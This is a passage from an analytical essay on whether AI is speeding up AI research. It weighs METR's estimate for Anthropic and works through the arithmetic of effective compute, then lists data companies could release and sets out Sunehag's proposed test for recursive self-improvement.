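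METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the speed-up is hard to check against this objection, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also thinks that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the break began, so the two accounts overlap. They differ about 2026, when progress should continue at a steady pace under the sceptical account but keep speeding up if growing help from AI is driving it.

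The choice of index also matters. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version of the ECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely because coding skills matter more for starting a feedback loop. But the focus on coding also makes the index narrower, and a company selling coding agents has good reason to train for it.

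A doubled pace is hard to reconcile with the surveys. Suppose training compute had been growing fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew 12-fold. Doubling the pace of capability growth would mean growing effective compute 144-fold a year. If training compute still grows fourfold, software efficiency has to grow 36-fold, more than three times its old rate on a logarithmic scale. Under the Jones law with *λ* at 0.5, that takes over ten times as much research effort, a larger uplift than anyone at Anthropic is reporting.

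This arithmetic is rough, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation. Part of the speed-up probably came from something other than general software efficiency, such as reasoning training or a focus on the tested skills. Otherwise, the standard model understates what AI adds to research. This doesn't show whether the pace would keep rising with a fixed number of staff and chips, because Anthropic was adding both.

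### Records that would settle more

Many of these arguments are about facts the companies already know. Cunningham and colleagues published a wish list of data they think companies could share. The table matches its main items to the gaps in the evidence and also lists what would make the loss records usable.

| Quantity | Public evidence | What companies could release |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency | Outside estimates, weak for models since 2024 | Training compute of each model, including post-training, and efficiency at several scales |
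| Growth of research effort | Headcounts and some spending on chips | Yearly research spending, with an index of input prices |
| AI labour's share of research | OpenAI's 100-fold rise, with no starting level | Spending on running models for research |
| Value of a more capable model | Self-reported uplift and merged code | Trials that give researchers stronger or weaker models at random |
| What AI contributes by itself | Contests and benchmarks | The share of technical advances that AI produced, and the returns to spending on AI, people and mixed teams |
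| Pretraining loss | Curves from OpenAI and Anthropic | Compute for each model, and losses on several kinds of text |

The trials are the most valuable item, because existing ones mostly compare working with AI to working without it, while the feedback loop depends on how much it helps to make a good model slightly better. A company could give half of its teams a new model a month before the others and compare how much each group improves the software. The delay might slow the teams that wait, but far less than giving up AI altogether would.

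Companies have reasons to keep some of the rest secret. Anthropic said that it redacted METR's assessment to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers, and a detailed record of software efficiency would probably contain such information. Spending shares and staff numbers reveal less about how to build a better model, and publishing them alone would narrow the range of *r*.

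Sunehag's *From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026) proposes a test of whether a system that helped produce its successor has made the next improvement easier, which these records could eventually support. There is a gain if the successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor would need, or a larger one with the same resources. Sunehag counts this as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue along a sequence of systems, each of which helps produce the next.

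Suppose model A needs 1,000 hours of computing to find a 1 per cent improvement to the current software. A helps to build model B, which can find a further 1 per cent in 800 hours, and B helps to build C, which needs 700. The computing needed for each improvement has fallen for two generations. If C needed 900 hours instead, the decline would have ended with B, even if the company had bought ten times as many chips and was finding improvements faster than ever. Progress can speed up while each improvement takes more work, and Sunehag cites the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured as a reason to distinguish the speed of progress from the work each improvement takes.

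The test also requires counting human and machine work separately. An AI agent might cut the human work behind an improvement from 100 hours to 10 while raising the machine work a hundredfold. A company limited by people's time would then get the improvement sooner, but one with no spare chips would get it later.

METR's expenditure horizon comes fairly close to measuring the returns to AI self-improvement, because it gives successive models the same problem and records what they achieve for their cost. Opus 4.8 did much better than Opus 4.1. But all of METR's agents started from the same March 2026 record, so the study shows only that newer models are better at improving on one fixed starting point. In Sunehag's test, each model would start from software that its predecessor had already improved, so the easy gains would be gone.
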